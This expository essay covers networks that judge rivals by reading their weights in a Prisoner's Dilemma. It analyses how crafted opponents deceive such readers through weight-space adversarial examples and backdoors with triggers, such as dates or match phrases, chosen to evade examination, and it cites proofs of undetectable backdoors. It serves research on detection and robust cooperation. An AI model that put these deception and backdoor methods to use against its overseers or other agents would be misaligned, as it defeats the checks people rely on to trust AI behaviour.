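# Crafted opponents that deceive neural networks reading their weights

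## How a network could judge a rival by its weights, and how it could be deceived

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task. Anyone who has the weights can copy the network, run it or study it before it acts. Game theorists have described how two agents that can inspect each other in this way might cooperate where self-interested players ordinarily would not. Each inspects the other before the game and cooperates only if it finds that the other will too. If the agents are neural networks, a *reader* would do the inspecting. A reader is a network or other learned procedure that takes another network's weights as input and judges how that network will behave. The arrangement is safe only if the reader judges correctly, and a rival could choose its weights so that the reader misjudges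 it. A network built like that is a *crafted opponent*. Game theory, cryptography and laboratory experiments all bear on how successful crafted opponents could be, though most of the experiments concern networks that classify images or process text, and few concern networks that play games.

### The dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. The payoffs here come from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022). G is any number above 1, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

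| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | G, G | 0, G + 1 |
| **Defect** | G + 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the rival does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating: G + 1 instead of G if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. A player who cooperates raises the rival's payoff by G. With G = 3, two players who both defect get 1 each, while two who both cooperate get 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

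### Programs that read each other

The outcome can change if the players hand in programs that choose for them, and each program receives the other's code as input. The idea dates from the 1980s. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz gave it its standard form, *program equilibrium*, which is a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by handing in a different one. The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the rival's program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and each player gets G. If one player hands in anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Since G is more than 1, neither player gains by switching. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code does not guarantee cooperation.

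In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) count model weights among the things that can serve as programs, along with software code and company bylaws. They call it *mutual transparency* when each program has access to the other's inner workings.

Exact comparison is brittle, because two teams that both want to cooperate will build CliqueBots that defect on each other if they write the code slightly differently. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses logic instead, and its agents cooperate with differently written partners but never with a defector. A later program of this type, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a maximum length, that its rival will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof system proves only true statements, so a defector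 can never exploit DupocBot. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to need proof of the other's cooperation first.

The other method is to simulate the rival by running its program and observing what it does. Two programs that simulate each other could continue forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one fix, a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability and otherwise simulates its rival, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops.

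### Why networks need a learned judgement

Neural networks make all of these methods harder to use. Two training runs from different random starting points produce different weights even when the resulting networks behave alike, and reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the function, as Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*. An exact-copy test would therefore reject nearly every suitable partner. Proof search suits short programs with explicit conditions, which trained networks lack. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that if two networks take each other as input, at least one must take in a network with at least as many weights as it has, whereas most successes of machine learning involve networks far larger than their inputs. They knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to play under full transparency,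 and they proposed showing each agent only a single number, its similarity to the other.

The remaining option is a learned judgement, which will sometimes be wrong. A *conditional cooperator* is an agent that cooperates when its reader accepts the opponent and defects otherwise. The reader's acceptance rate, *a*, is the probability that it accepts an honest conditional cooperator. Its false acceptance rate, *f*, is the probability that it accepts a crafted opponent that will defect. CliqueBot has *a* = 1 and *f* = 0 when it faces only copies of itself and defectors, but we should not expect either value from a learned reader.

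The nearest formal model of play between networks sidesteps the second kind of error. In Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), *Parametric Open Source Games*, each player chooses parameters, and behaviour depends on both players' choices. In the simplest version a player picks one number θ and cooperates with probability

σ(θ + γθ′),

where θ′ is the rival's number, γ measures how strongly behaviour responds to it, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Suppose both players start at zero and each selfishly adjusts their own number. Below a critical γ they drift towards defection, and above it towards cooperation. With the payoffs in the table, the formula of Todorov and colleagues puts the critical value at 1/G. The reason is visible in the payoffs: a little more cooperation costs the player 1 per unit and draws γ units of cooperation from the rival, worth G each.

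In that simple model, the rival reads the same number that affects the player's behaviour, so a player cannot look more cooperative without becoming more cooperative. This is not guaranteed for a network with thousands of weights, because some changes to its weights may affect what a rival concludes while hardly affecting what the network does. Deception depends on finding those changes.

### How a reader learns

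The standard method comes from work on detecting tampered networks. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes it for any yes-or-no property. An investigator trains a set of networks, called *shadow models*, some with the property and some without, and labels each accordingly. The investigator then turns each shadow model into a list of features and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the features. To judge an unfamiliar network, the investigator computes its features in the same way and feeds them to the classifier.

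For the dilemma, the property would be something like "defects against an honest conditional cooperator", and the trainer would label the shadow models by letting them play. This extrapolates from the work of Xu and colleagues, who used classifiers of images, speech, text and tabular data. It also adds a difficulty that those classifiers do not have, because a conditional cooperator's action depends on whom it meets. Its label therefore depends on which rivals the trainer chooses, and a network that behaves well against those may behave differently against others.

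The choice of features matters. Han and colleagues trace how readers built on weights have developed. Early ones used summary statistics of the weight matrices or fed the raw numbers to a standard classifier. These often failed on unfamiliar architectures, partly because they ignored that reordering a network's neurons leaves it the same network. Newer readers give the same answer for every ordering, either through specially constructed layers or by treating the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. Other readers skip the weights, run a fixed or learned set of test inputs through the network, and use the outputs as features. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect these outputs, but they only show how the network behaves on the inputs tested.

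Readers of this kind can predict a network's accuracy or training settings from its weights. They learned to do so from large collections of trained networks. One collection listed by Han and colleagues holds 120,000 small image classifiers, but their entry for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet holds only ten models. Shadow models are scarcest for large networks, where an undetected defector would presumably matter most.

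General language models can also read weights, without being built by this recipe. In 2026 several groups gave such models weights as text and asked what the networks did. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) is closest to the case here, because it used recurrent networks of 1,218 weights that play repeated two-player games. A mid-size open model from DeepSeek was given the weights but had no way to run the network. In 62 of 66 replies it recovered the network's strategy, correct for every sequence of opponent moves up to ten rounds. Reordering, rescaling and padding the hidden units did not measurably reduce its accuracy. On the six strategies that appeared in every version, the model recovered the strategies of 18 of 18 scrambled networks and 16 of 18 unscrambled ones.

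Larger networks are harder to read. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Ahmed tested Claude Opus 5.5 without tools at about 125,000 weights. The model did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers and filled in the rest from its knowledge of famous datasets. It mistook a network that classifies satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal pictures. After Ahmed shuffled another network's weights until its accuracy fell below chance, the model still named the dataset the network came from, with 45% confidence. Most of these results come from single runs, but the errors suggest that an attacker could try making a network resemble something familiar.

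Numerical tools help models read weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) let models analyse weights with code but not run the networks, and on ten reading tasks GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744. Those tasks mostly ask what a network does or where a component sits. There is less evidence that models can identify dispositions, such as cooperativeness. Ahmed recounts an earlier experiment by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play, but could not tell which of two language models was sycophantic until it could inspect their attention patterns as well as their weights. None of these experiments tested a model against a network designed to mislead it.

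### Two deceptions

An *adversarial example* is usually an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. A reader's input is another network, so the attacker alters that network's weights. Shor and Fetaya (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, carried out such attacks on classifiers whose inputs are small networks that each encode a piece of data. A *weight-space adversarial example* is a change to a network's weights that alters the reader's verdict without a matching change in the network's behaviour, or alters the behaviour without changing the verdict.

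A *backdoor*, also called a "trojan", is hidden behaviour built into a network, and a *trigger* is the input pattern that activates it. Xu and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign classifier that handles ordinary signs correctly but reads a stop sign as a speed limit when a particular sticker is on it. An owner who tests the network on normal signs sees nothing wrong. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data or, without access to that data, by modifying and retraining a finished network.

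Both ideas also apply to the dilemma. Here *w* is the opponent's weights, R(*w*) is the reader's verdict on them, and *x* is everything the opponent receives as input when it plays, including the weights of the player it faces.

In the first deception, the attacker starts with a network that defects in the match and whose weights the reader rejects. The attacker then searches for altered weights *w′* such that R(*w′*) is "accept" and the network still defects. The altered network defects consistently, so running it under match conditions would reveal the defection, but the reader's inference from weights to behaviour fails. If the reader ignores the order of neurons, reordering them cannot change its verdict, but it remains vulnerable to any other change that affects the verdict more than the behaviour.

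In the second attack, the attacker starts with a cooperator that the reader accepts and adds a backdoor. The modified network cooperates for every *x* that anyone examined, and defects when *x* contains the trigger. A reader that relies on outputs can therefore be right about every case it checked and still lose. Checking every input is sometimes possible. Crayton's networks see only a rival's past moves, and there are 2,047 move sequences of up to ten rounds. But a network that takes another network's weights as input has far too many possible inputs to check.

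The trigger for defection must appear in the real match but not in the examination. The most convenient trigger would be the victim's own weights, so that the opponent defects against this one network and cooperates with all others, but a careful reader would test that case. The attacker would do better with a trigger the examination cannot easily reproduce, such as a date or a phrase in the match instructions.

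Either way, if the deception works, the crafted opponent gets G + 1 and the conditional cooperator gets 0, which is less than the 1 it would have got by defecting without reading anyone's weights.

### What each side knows

Security researchers distinguish *white-box* access, in which someone sees a network's weights, from *black-box* access, in which they see only its outputs. They pay special attention to *adaptive attackers*, who know the detection method and design a network to evade it. A company that screens models for backdoors can try to keep its detector private, but a conditional cooperator under mutual transparency cannot, because its reader is part of the network it shows to its rival. The attacker can copy the reader, test candidate weights on it as often as they like, and search efficiently using its gradients (the direction to move each weight to raise the chance of acceptance).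 White-box access is therefore the normal condition here, though it would be a pessimistic assumption in other settings.

Having players submit their programs simultaneously is weak protection against crafted opponents, even though the attacker does not have the reader in hand while building one. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching programs while the other's program stays the same, and the best switch may exploit every detail of that program. In practice, a developer who enters the same agent in many matches also reveals it to every later rival.

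Hiding only the reader does not solve the problem either, because the reader makes an agent's cooperation conditional, and a rival who cannot see it cannot confirm that cooperation will be returned. Duclaux and colleagues model intermediate cases, in which each program receives only partial information about the other, perhaps from black-box queries. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium.

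An agent can keep its random choices hidden even when its rival can read its weights. The programs in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) may randomize their actions in response to a rival's program, and a reader can likewise make random choices during play, such as which test inputs to use. For this reason, Xu and colleagues built a version of their detector, MNTD, that picks part of itself at random at run time. The attacker then knows the range of readers it might face but not which one, so it has to find weights that deceive most of them. The random choice must come after both players have submitted, because a rival could read a random seed stored in the submitted weights.

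## Game theory: how much deception cooperation can survive

Conditional cooperators can cooperate even if the reader makes some mistakes. A rival who could build a crafted opponent will still do better with an honest network if the reader rejects crafted opponents often enough, because a rejected defector earns only 1, while an accepted cooperator earns G. The payoffs therefore set an upper limit on the false acceptance rate *f*, but they do not determine whether real readers stay below it.

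### The limit on false acceptance

The limit derived here is an original calculation from the payoff table, not a published theorem. In that table, a player gets 1 for defecting, plus G if the rival cooperates. The player's expected payoff is therefore their own probability of defecting plus G times the rival's probability of cooperating. It doesn't depend on whether the two readers tend to err in the same matches.

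Suppose two conditional cooperators meet, and each one's reader accepts the other with probability *a*. Each cooperates with probability *a* and defects otherwise, so each earns

Ga + (1 − a).

Now one player hands in a crafted opponent that always defects. It gets 1 for defecting every time, and the remaining conditional cooperator accepts it, and so cooperates, with probability *f*. The crafted opponent earns

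Gf + 1.

The switch does not pay if the second amount is no larger than the first, which means

f ≤ a(1 − 1/G).

With G = 3 and *a* = 0.9, honest players earn 2.8 each and the limit is 0.6, so a reader could accept crafted opponents more than half the time and a rival would still gain nothing by submitting one. Constant defection adds only 0.9 to the rival's payoff, while each lost acceptance reduces it by 3. Making the reader stricter does not necessarily help, because it may also accept fewer honest networks, and the limit falls in proportion to *a*. If honest networks pass only half the time, the limit is 0.33.

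A limit of 0.6 is stricter than it looks, because it applies to the acceptance rate of the best crafted opponent the rival can find, not the average over a collection of them. If the reader is deterministic and the rival has a copy of it, that rate is 1 as soon as one candidate passes, which is above the limit for every G. An intermediate *f* requires a verdict that the rival cannot predict, so a reader's random choices during play matter.

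*Translucent Players* (2016) derives a similar condition for human cooperation. It assumes that people who intend to cooperate believe that if they switch to defecting, another player will notice with probability α and defect in response. With two players and the payoffs used here, switching earns 1 + (1 − α)G on average and cooperating earns G, so cooperating is the better choice if α is at least 1/G. This is the limit above with *a* = 1 and *f* = 1 − α.

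The limit is tighter where crafted opponents are already common. Suppose they make up a share *s* of a large population, and everyone else is a conditional cooperator. A conditional cooperator that meets a crafted opponent earns 1 − *f*, since it gets nothing whenever its reader errs, while two crafted opponents that meet earn 1 each. Conditional cooperators then do at least as well as crafted opponents only if

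f ≤ (1 − s)a(G − 1) / ((1 − s)G + s).

For G = 3 and *a* = 0.9, the limit drops from 0.6 when crafted opponents are very rare to 0.45 when they are half the population and 0.15 when they are nine-tenths. A reader that can keep crafted opponents out may therefore be too weak to remove them once they are established.

Philosophers have debated a similar calculation. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* that a rational person would adopt a disposition to cooperate with people who share it, if people can recognise one another's dispositions well enough. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added accidental exploitation to Gauthier's model and worked out how well people must recognise dispositions for the argument to hold. He still found it defective as an argument about strategic choice, because it arguably covers only one person entering a population of others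 who follow simple rules rather than choosing rationally. The population calculation above has the same weakness, since it holds everyone else's network fixed. The two-player limit is sounder because it applies to both players at once, but it shows only that honest play is one equilibrium, and constant defection by both players is still another.

### The cost of disguise

Building a crafted opponent takes effort and computing time. If this costs *c*, in the same units as the payoffs, the limit rises to

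f ≤ a(1 − 1/G) + c/G.

With G = 3 and *a* = 0.9, deducting 0.3 from the attacker's payoff for the work of disguise raises the limit from 0.6 to 0.7. With a deduction of 1.2, disguise is not worthwhile even if the reader always accepts it. But an attacker does this work once and can reuse the result. Spread over a thousand matches, a deduction of 1.2 is only 0.0012 per match, which has almost no effect on the limit.

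Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, modeled an evolving population in which each individual has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels cost more but give some chance of deceiving less sophisticated opponents about one's preferences and intentions. If the deception fails, both players see each other's true preferences. The *effective cost of deception* is the smallest ratio, across levels, of a level's cost to the probability that someone at that level deceives an opponent at the lowest level. Heller and Mohlin proved that an outcome with the highest total payoff is stable if and only if a player's gain from deviating unilaterally is smaller than this effective cost. The theorem covers games in which a player can punish a deviator and the payoffs have no special coincidences.

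In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 1. Applied to this game, the theorem implies that deception that works half the time would have to subtract more than 0.5 from the deceiver's payoff for cooperation to be stable. If deception subtracts nothing, cooperation is unstable however rarely deception succeeds.

This is much stricter than a limit of 0.6 for disguise with no payoff deduction, and the difference lies in what happens when deception fails. Would-be deceivers in Heller and Mohlin's model know whether they have succeeded before they act. If they have failed, they can still cooperate and receive cooperation in return, so an attempt reduces their payoff only by the deduction for their sophistication. A crafted opponent that always defects cannot switch to cooperation, so it earns only 1 when the reader rejects it. A backdoor gives the attacker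 part of this flexibility, since a backdoored network can cooperate in most matches and defect in a chosen few.

### Opponents that defect only sometimes

Suppose a backdoored opponent meets its trigger in a share *q* of its encounters and defects in those. In the rest it acts as an ordinary conditional cooperator. Suppose also that the backdoor leaves some trace in the weights, which lowers the network's acceptance rate from *a* to *a* − *d*. Its average payoff is

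G(a − d) + q + (1 − q)(1 − a).

Subtracting the honest payoff, Ga + (1 − a), leaves qa − Gd. The backdoor therefore pays only if

d < qa/G.

With G = 3, *a* = 1 and *q* = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.033. A reader that rejects backdoored networks at least 3.3 percentage points more often than honest ones removes the incentive to plant this backdoor. Setting *q* = 1 turns the opponent into a constant defector and gives the earlier limit again. For *a* = 0.9 the two limits are:

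| G | Highest tolerable *f* for a constant defector | Drop in acceptance that deters a backdoor with *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.009 |

Both limits are easier to meet when cooperation is worth more. The required drops look small, but the reader has to produce them from weaker evidence, because a backdoored network behaves exactly like an honest one until the trigger appears. If the reader finds no trace of the backdoor, *d* is 0 and any backdoor benefits the player who plants it, even if it is triggered only once in a million matches. Cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no efficient reader can detect, for which *d* is practically zero.

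Testers would also find it hard to confirm that a reader achieves a small drop. Near an acceptance rate of 0.9, they would need about 800 honest and 800 backdoored networks for a difference of 0.03 to equal two standard errors. That is feasible for small networks, but not for networks that cost millions of dollars to train.

The calculation so far treats all matches as equally important, whereas an attacker would save the trigger for valuable ones. If the triggered encounters carry stakes *m* times as high as the others, the backdoor pays as long as

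d < qma / (G(1 − q + qm)).

With *m* = 10 and the other numbers as before (G = 3, *a* = 1, *q* = 0.1), the required drop rises from 0.033 to about 0.175. A backdoor that defects on rare, important occasions is therefore much harder to deter than one that defects equally often but at random.

### Cooperation based on similarity

These calculations take the reader's error rates as given. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* instead derives the rival's response from a simple signal. Each player submits a policy, and before acting, each policy receives one number that measures how different the two policies are. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the agents might see that their policies came from the same code base.

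The simplest policies consist of a threshold θ. Such a policy cooperates if the difference it perceives is at most θ, and defects otherwise. The perceived difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus some noise Z, which each player draws separately:

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z.

Suppose G = 3 and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Player 1 submits a threshold of 1/2 and Player 2 submits 3/4, so the distance is 1/4. Player 1 cooperates if Z is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4, and Player 2 cooperates if Z is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/2. On average, Player 1 earns 0.75 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.25 and Player 2 earns 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.25. Player 1 has exploited Player 2 but would have earned more by also submitting 3/4, because both would then have cooperated three-quarters of the time and earned an average of 2.5 each.

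If both players submit a threshold of 1, they always cooperate and earn 3. Suppose Player 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount *x*. Both players now perceive a larger difference, so Player 2 cooperates with probability 1 − *x*. Player 1 cooperates with probability 1 − 2*x*, because its threshold is also lower. Player 1 gains 2*x* from defecting more but loses 3*x* from Player 2's response, so it ends up worse off.

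Proposition 1 in the paper generalises this example. If G is at least 2 and the noise is uniform between 0 and some maximum ε, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, both thresholds are 0 or lower and both players always defect. In the other, both players submit the same threshold, which can be any number above 0 and up to ε. At ε they always cooperate, and at lower thresholds they cooperate some of the time.

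The distribution of the noise matters, but the amount doesn't, because players can scale their thresholds to match it. For G = 2 and noise with a single peak, Proposition 2 shows that the common threshold cannot lie above the peak. If the noise is normally distributed, the players therefore cooperate at most half the time. If the noise has no upper bound, full cooperation is impossible for every G.

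According to the paper's *folk theorem*, some signal could support an outcome exactly when that outcome gives each player at least their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff a hostile rival can force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies. For G = 2, an outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two-thirds of the time also qualifies. Players who read each other's full source code could reach the same set of outcomes.

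A noise-free binary signal is enough. In the proof, the signal is 0 if both players submit the intended policies and 1 if either submits anything else. Each policy plays its part of the outcome when it receives 0 and punishes the rival when it receives 1. The signal can be chosen freely in the proof, so it can reveal every deviation, which corresponds to a reader with *f* = 0.

### The 1/G condition

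The threshold example, the limit on *f* and the backdoor calculation all depend on one ratio. A player who defects more often by some small probability gains that probability times 1. If the rival's cooperation falls by *r* for each unit of extra defection, the player loses *r* times G. Extra defection is unprofitable if

r ≥ 1/G.

In the threshold example, Player 1's cooperation falls by 2*x* and Player 2's by *x*, so *r* is 1/2 and cooperation requires G to be at least 2. With noise between 0 and 1, each 0.1 rise in the signal lowers a threshold player's cooperation by 0.1. The signal must therefore rise by at least 1/G per unit of extra defection. For G = 3, a player who defects 30 percentage points more often must appear at least 0.1 more different.

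Threshold policies make this easy to satisfy, because a player can defect more only by lowering the threshold, which is what the signal measures. An appendix to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* allows more flexible policies, which set a probability of cooperating for each value of the signal. The difference between two of these policies is the average gap between their probabilities over all signal values from 0 to some number K. But when near-copies play each other, the signal only takes values close to the noise range, from 0 to ε. A player can cooperate less in that narrow range alone, and the average gap over the whole range will still be small.

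The appendix works this out for a policy whose cooperation falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the perceived difference rises from 0 to *b*. Two copies are in equilibrium if and only if

1 + bK/ε ≤ G.

With ε = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the condition requires G to be at least 3 if K is 1, and at least 5 if K is 2. Doubling K makes cooperation harder to sustain, even though it only adds situations that do not arise in the match. The same problem would affect a reader that scores networks by their average behaviour over many test inputs, since a network could change its behaviour on the few inputs that matter with little effect on its score.

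The same paper briefly models outright deception. Each player tries to force the rival's signal to 0, so that the rival sees a perfect copy, and succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempt fails, the rival sees the ordinary signal and never learns of the attempt. The printed condition for cooperation, Gp ≥ 0, is always true and is probably a misprint. Comparing full cooperation with constant defection gives Gp ≥ 1 instead. Since *f* here is 1 − *p*, this is again the limit on false acceptance with *a* = 1. For G = 3, cooperation could survive deception that succeeds up to two-thirds of the time.

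### Players who choose parameters

In the general model of Todorov and colleagues, each player chooses a list of parameters from a bounded set, and a continuous function converts both players' lists into probabilities of each action. Players learn by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving each parameter in the direction that raises their own payoff. An equilibrium always exists if players may choose their parameters at random. One also exists without randomising if, roughly, each player's payoff has a single peak as that player's own parameters vary.

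In their sigmoid model, where a player cooperates with probability σ(θ + γθ′), the critical value of the coupling γ comes from a formula for symmetric games with two actions. Write R for the payoff of mutual cooperation, S for being exploited, T for exploiting the rival and P for mutual defection. For players who start near zero, the critical value is

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

Substituting G, 0, G + 1 and 1 gives a critical value of 1/G whenever the two players are equally cooperative. Here γ takes the place of *r* above. With other payoffs, the critical value can shift as the players learn. The Prisoner's Dilemma used in Todorov and colleagues' experiments has payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and its critical value is 1/4 near full defection, 3/7 at the midpoint and 2/3 near full cooperation. Todorov and colleagues simulated four games at 100 values of γ, with 20 random starts for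 each, and the players switched to cooperation close to the predicted values.

The critical value only concerns small adjustments, and a player might still gain from a large one. Each θ can range from −5 to 5, and learning usually ends at one of the extremes, so Todorov and colleagues also test whether mutual cooperation at 5 is an equilibrium. They hold the rival at 5, calculate the player's payoff for every θ in the range, and check whether it is highest at 5. It is when γ = 1.5, but when γ = 0.7 a player can gain about 1 point by moving far down the range, even though 0.7 is above the critical value.

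The same failure occurs with G = 3, where the critical value is only 1/3. If a player lowers its θ from 5 to −5 while the rival stays at 5, the player's probability of cooperating falls to σ(−1.5), or 0.18, but the rival's falls only to σ(1.5), or 0.82, because its θ is still high. The player earns 0.82 + 3 × 0.82 = 3.27, compared with almost exactly 3 for staying at 5. A reader can therefore respond strongly enough to slight changes in an opponent but too weakly to a drastic one.

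Todorov and colleagues then made the response to the rival more flexible. The probability of cooperating becomes σ(αθ + βθ′ + h), where h is the output of a small neural network with inputs θ², θ′² and θθ′. With these inputs, the network has no effect on small adjustments around zero, and the ratio β/α plays the role of γ. With the ratio fixed at 1.5, play developed as in the sigmoid model with γ = 1.5.

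In another experiment, the players also learned α, β and the weights of the small network. They reached the same high joint payoffs when learning began at α = 1 and β = 1.5 (a warm start), but did not reliably find cooperation when both began at 0 (a cold start). Near a cold start, θ has almost no effect on either player's behaviour, so the gradient barely reflects the gains from conditional cooperation. Each condition had only five runs, but the results suggest that selfish learning can fail to find a cooperative arrangement that the networks can represent.

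### Parameters the rival does not read

A small original extension of the sigmoid model shows what happens when the rival reads only part of what determines a player's behaviour. Give each player a second number *u*, which affects that player's action but which the rival does not read. A player now cooperates with probability

p = σ(θ + u + γθ′).

Raising *u* slightly makes the player cooperate more, which costs the player something, and the rival's behaviour stays the same. The player's payoff therefore changes at the rate

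−p(1 − p),

which is negative whatever the rival does and however large γ is. For θ, when both players are equally cooperative, the rate is

(Gγ − 1)p(1 − p),

which is positive if γ is above 1/G. Selfish gradient ascent then raises θ and lowers *u* at the same time. The part that the rival reads becomes more cooperative, and the part that it does not read becomes less so.

Which effect is stronger depends on γ. If both players start at zero and adjust both numbers with the same step size, their actual cooperation rises at first only if

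(1 + γ)(Gγ − 1) > 1.

For G = 3, this raises the critical coupling from 0.33 to about 0.55. At γ = 0.5, each player's visible number rises while both players cooperate less and less. If *u* can fall without limit, no equilibrium includes cooperation, because each player can always gain by lowering *u* further. Cooperation can survive if *u* has a lower limit and θ has enough range to outweigh it.

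Each player in this example pursues its own payoff without intending to deceive, and the defection ends up in places the rival does not check. A network with thousands of weights has many more such places. A small change to the weights can affect both how often the network cooperates and how often the reader accepts it. Unless these two effects are exactly proportional across all possible changes, some combination of changes makes the network defect more while leaving its acceptance rate unchanged, to a first approximation. The result is a weight-space adversarial example that ordinary training can produce. Training an agent against a fixed reader, with payoff as the only reward, is likely to move it in that direction.

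A training run may end long before the drift causes cooperation to break down. Once a player cooperates 99.9% of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 at the start, so *u* moves about 250 times more slowly. The warm-start experiment may have ended too early to show a breakdown. Todorov and colleagues describe each player as learning its own α, β and network weights alongside θ. If the rival responds only to θ, the other parameters are unread, yet the players continued to cooperate. The experiment updated these parameters with a step size one-twentieth of that used for θ and ran for only 1,000 steps, so the players could have come close to full cooperation before the unread parameters had moved far. Longer runs with equal step sizes would test this explanation.

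### The assumption of honest signals

Most of these models assume a connection between what a player does and what the rival learns about it. In the threshold model, the signal comes from the policies that the players actually submitted, and its errors are random rather than designed. In the folk theorem, the signal is chosen to make the proof work. Todorov and colleagues assume full access to the rival's parameters and leave partial or noisy access to later work. Heller and Mohlin allow deception but take its chance of success at each level of sophistication as given, as the manipulation model does with *p*.

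These results give the consequences of an error rate once someone has measured it, so they cannot show that deceiving a reader is difficult. Whether a measured *f* of 0.3 today is reassuring depends on how the error rate would change if attackers and readers kept adapting to each other, and the results provide little information about that. Heller and Mohlin point out that earlier models of visible preferences are vulnerable to *mimics*, which signal a preference for cooperation and then defect against cooperators.

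An appendix to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes a game in which each player submits a policy and a tag, a number from 1 to 100 that the rival's policy can see. Nothing ties the tag to the policy, so a defector can carry any tag, and in every Nash equilibrium both players always defect. Still, simulated populations sometimes cooperate for a while. A group that shares a tag happens to cooperate and spreads, until a defector with the same tag appears and takes over the group. By then another cooperative tag may have emerged elsewhere.

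Cooperation could last in a version that biologists call the *green beard* effect, where a gene gives its carriers a visible trait, such as a green beard, and makes them generous to anyone else who has it. The gene can spread only if individuals without it cannot grow the beard. Weights are harder to fake than a tag because they determine how a network behaves. But a reader's verdict depends on the features it has learned to extract from the weights, and if an attacker can change those features without changing the behaviour, the verdict is no more reliable than a tag.

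## Cryptographic theory: backdoors that no efficient reader can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can give some networks a backdoor that nobody can detect in a reasonable amount of computing time, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Training a reader on more examples or giving it a better architecture would therefore not enable it to detect these backdoors.

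In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. The proofs concern classifiers with two possible outputs, so applying them to a network that chooses between cooperating and defecting is a small extrapolation.

### Two guarantees

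The proofs compare an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that also produces a key. Both procedures are random, so each can produce many different networks. An observer receives one network and accepts or rejects it. The observer's *advantage*, which is the quantity *d* from the payoff calculations, is the probability that it accepts an honestly trained network minus the probability that it accepts a backdoored one.

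The two procedures are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient observer has a negligible advantage. An observer is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by every fixed power of that size.

The black-box result applies to any model. The trainer adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Ordinary inputs fail the check, so the network processes them as before, but when an input has a valid signature, the added component determines the output. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

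This guarantee would not hide a crafted opponent from a player who sees its weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that inspecting the weights easily reveals the signature check, and a reader could reject any network that contains one. Testing the network's behaviour would still not expose the backdoor, because even with the full weights, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored network and the original differ.

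*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains the white-box case, in which the observer receives both the weights and the training data. The result covers *random feature* networks, which have one hidden layer. The trainer fills that layer with random numbers and fits only the output weights to the data. A dishonest trainer follows the same algorithm on the same data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. The numbers look like ordinary noise to everyone who doesn't know the pattern, but someone who does can flip the output by altering an input slightly.

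Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two versions of this result. The first concerns networks with cosine units and assumes that it is hard to find a very short step between points of a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. The second concerns networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and assumes that it is hard to notice when random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction. Eggen and colleagues point out that an observer's advantage over guessing in the ReLU version tends to zero as networks grow, but too slowly to count as negligible.

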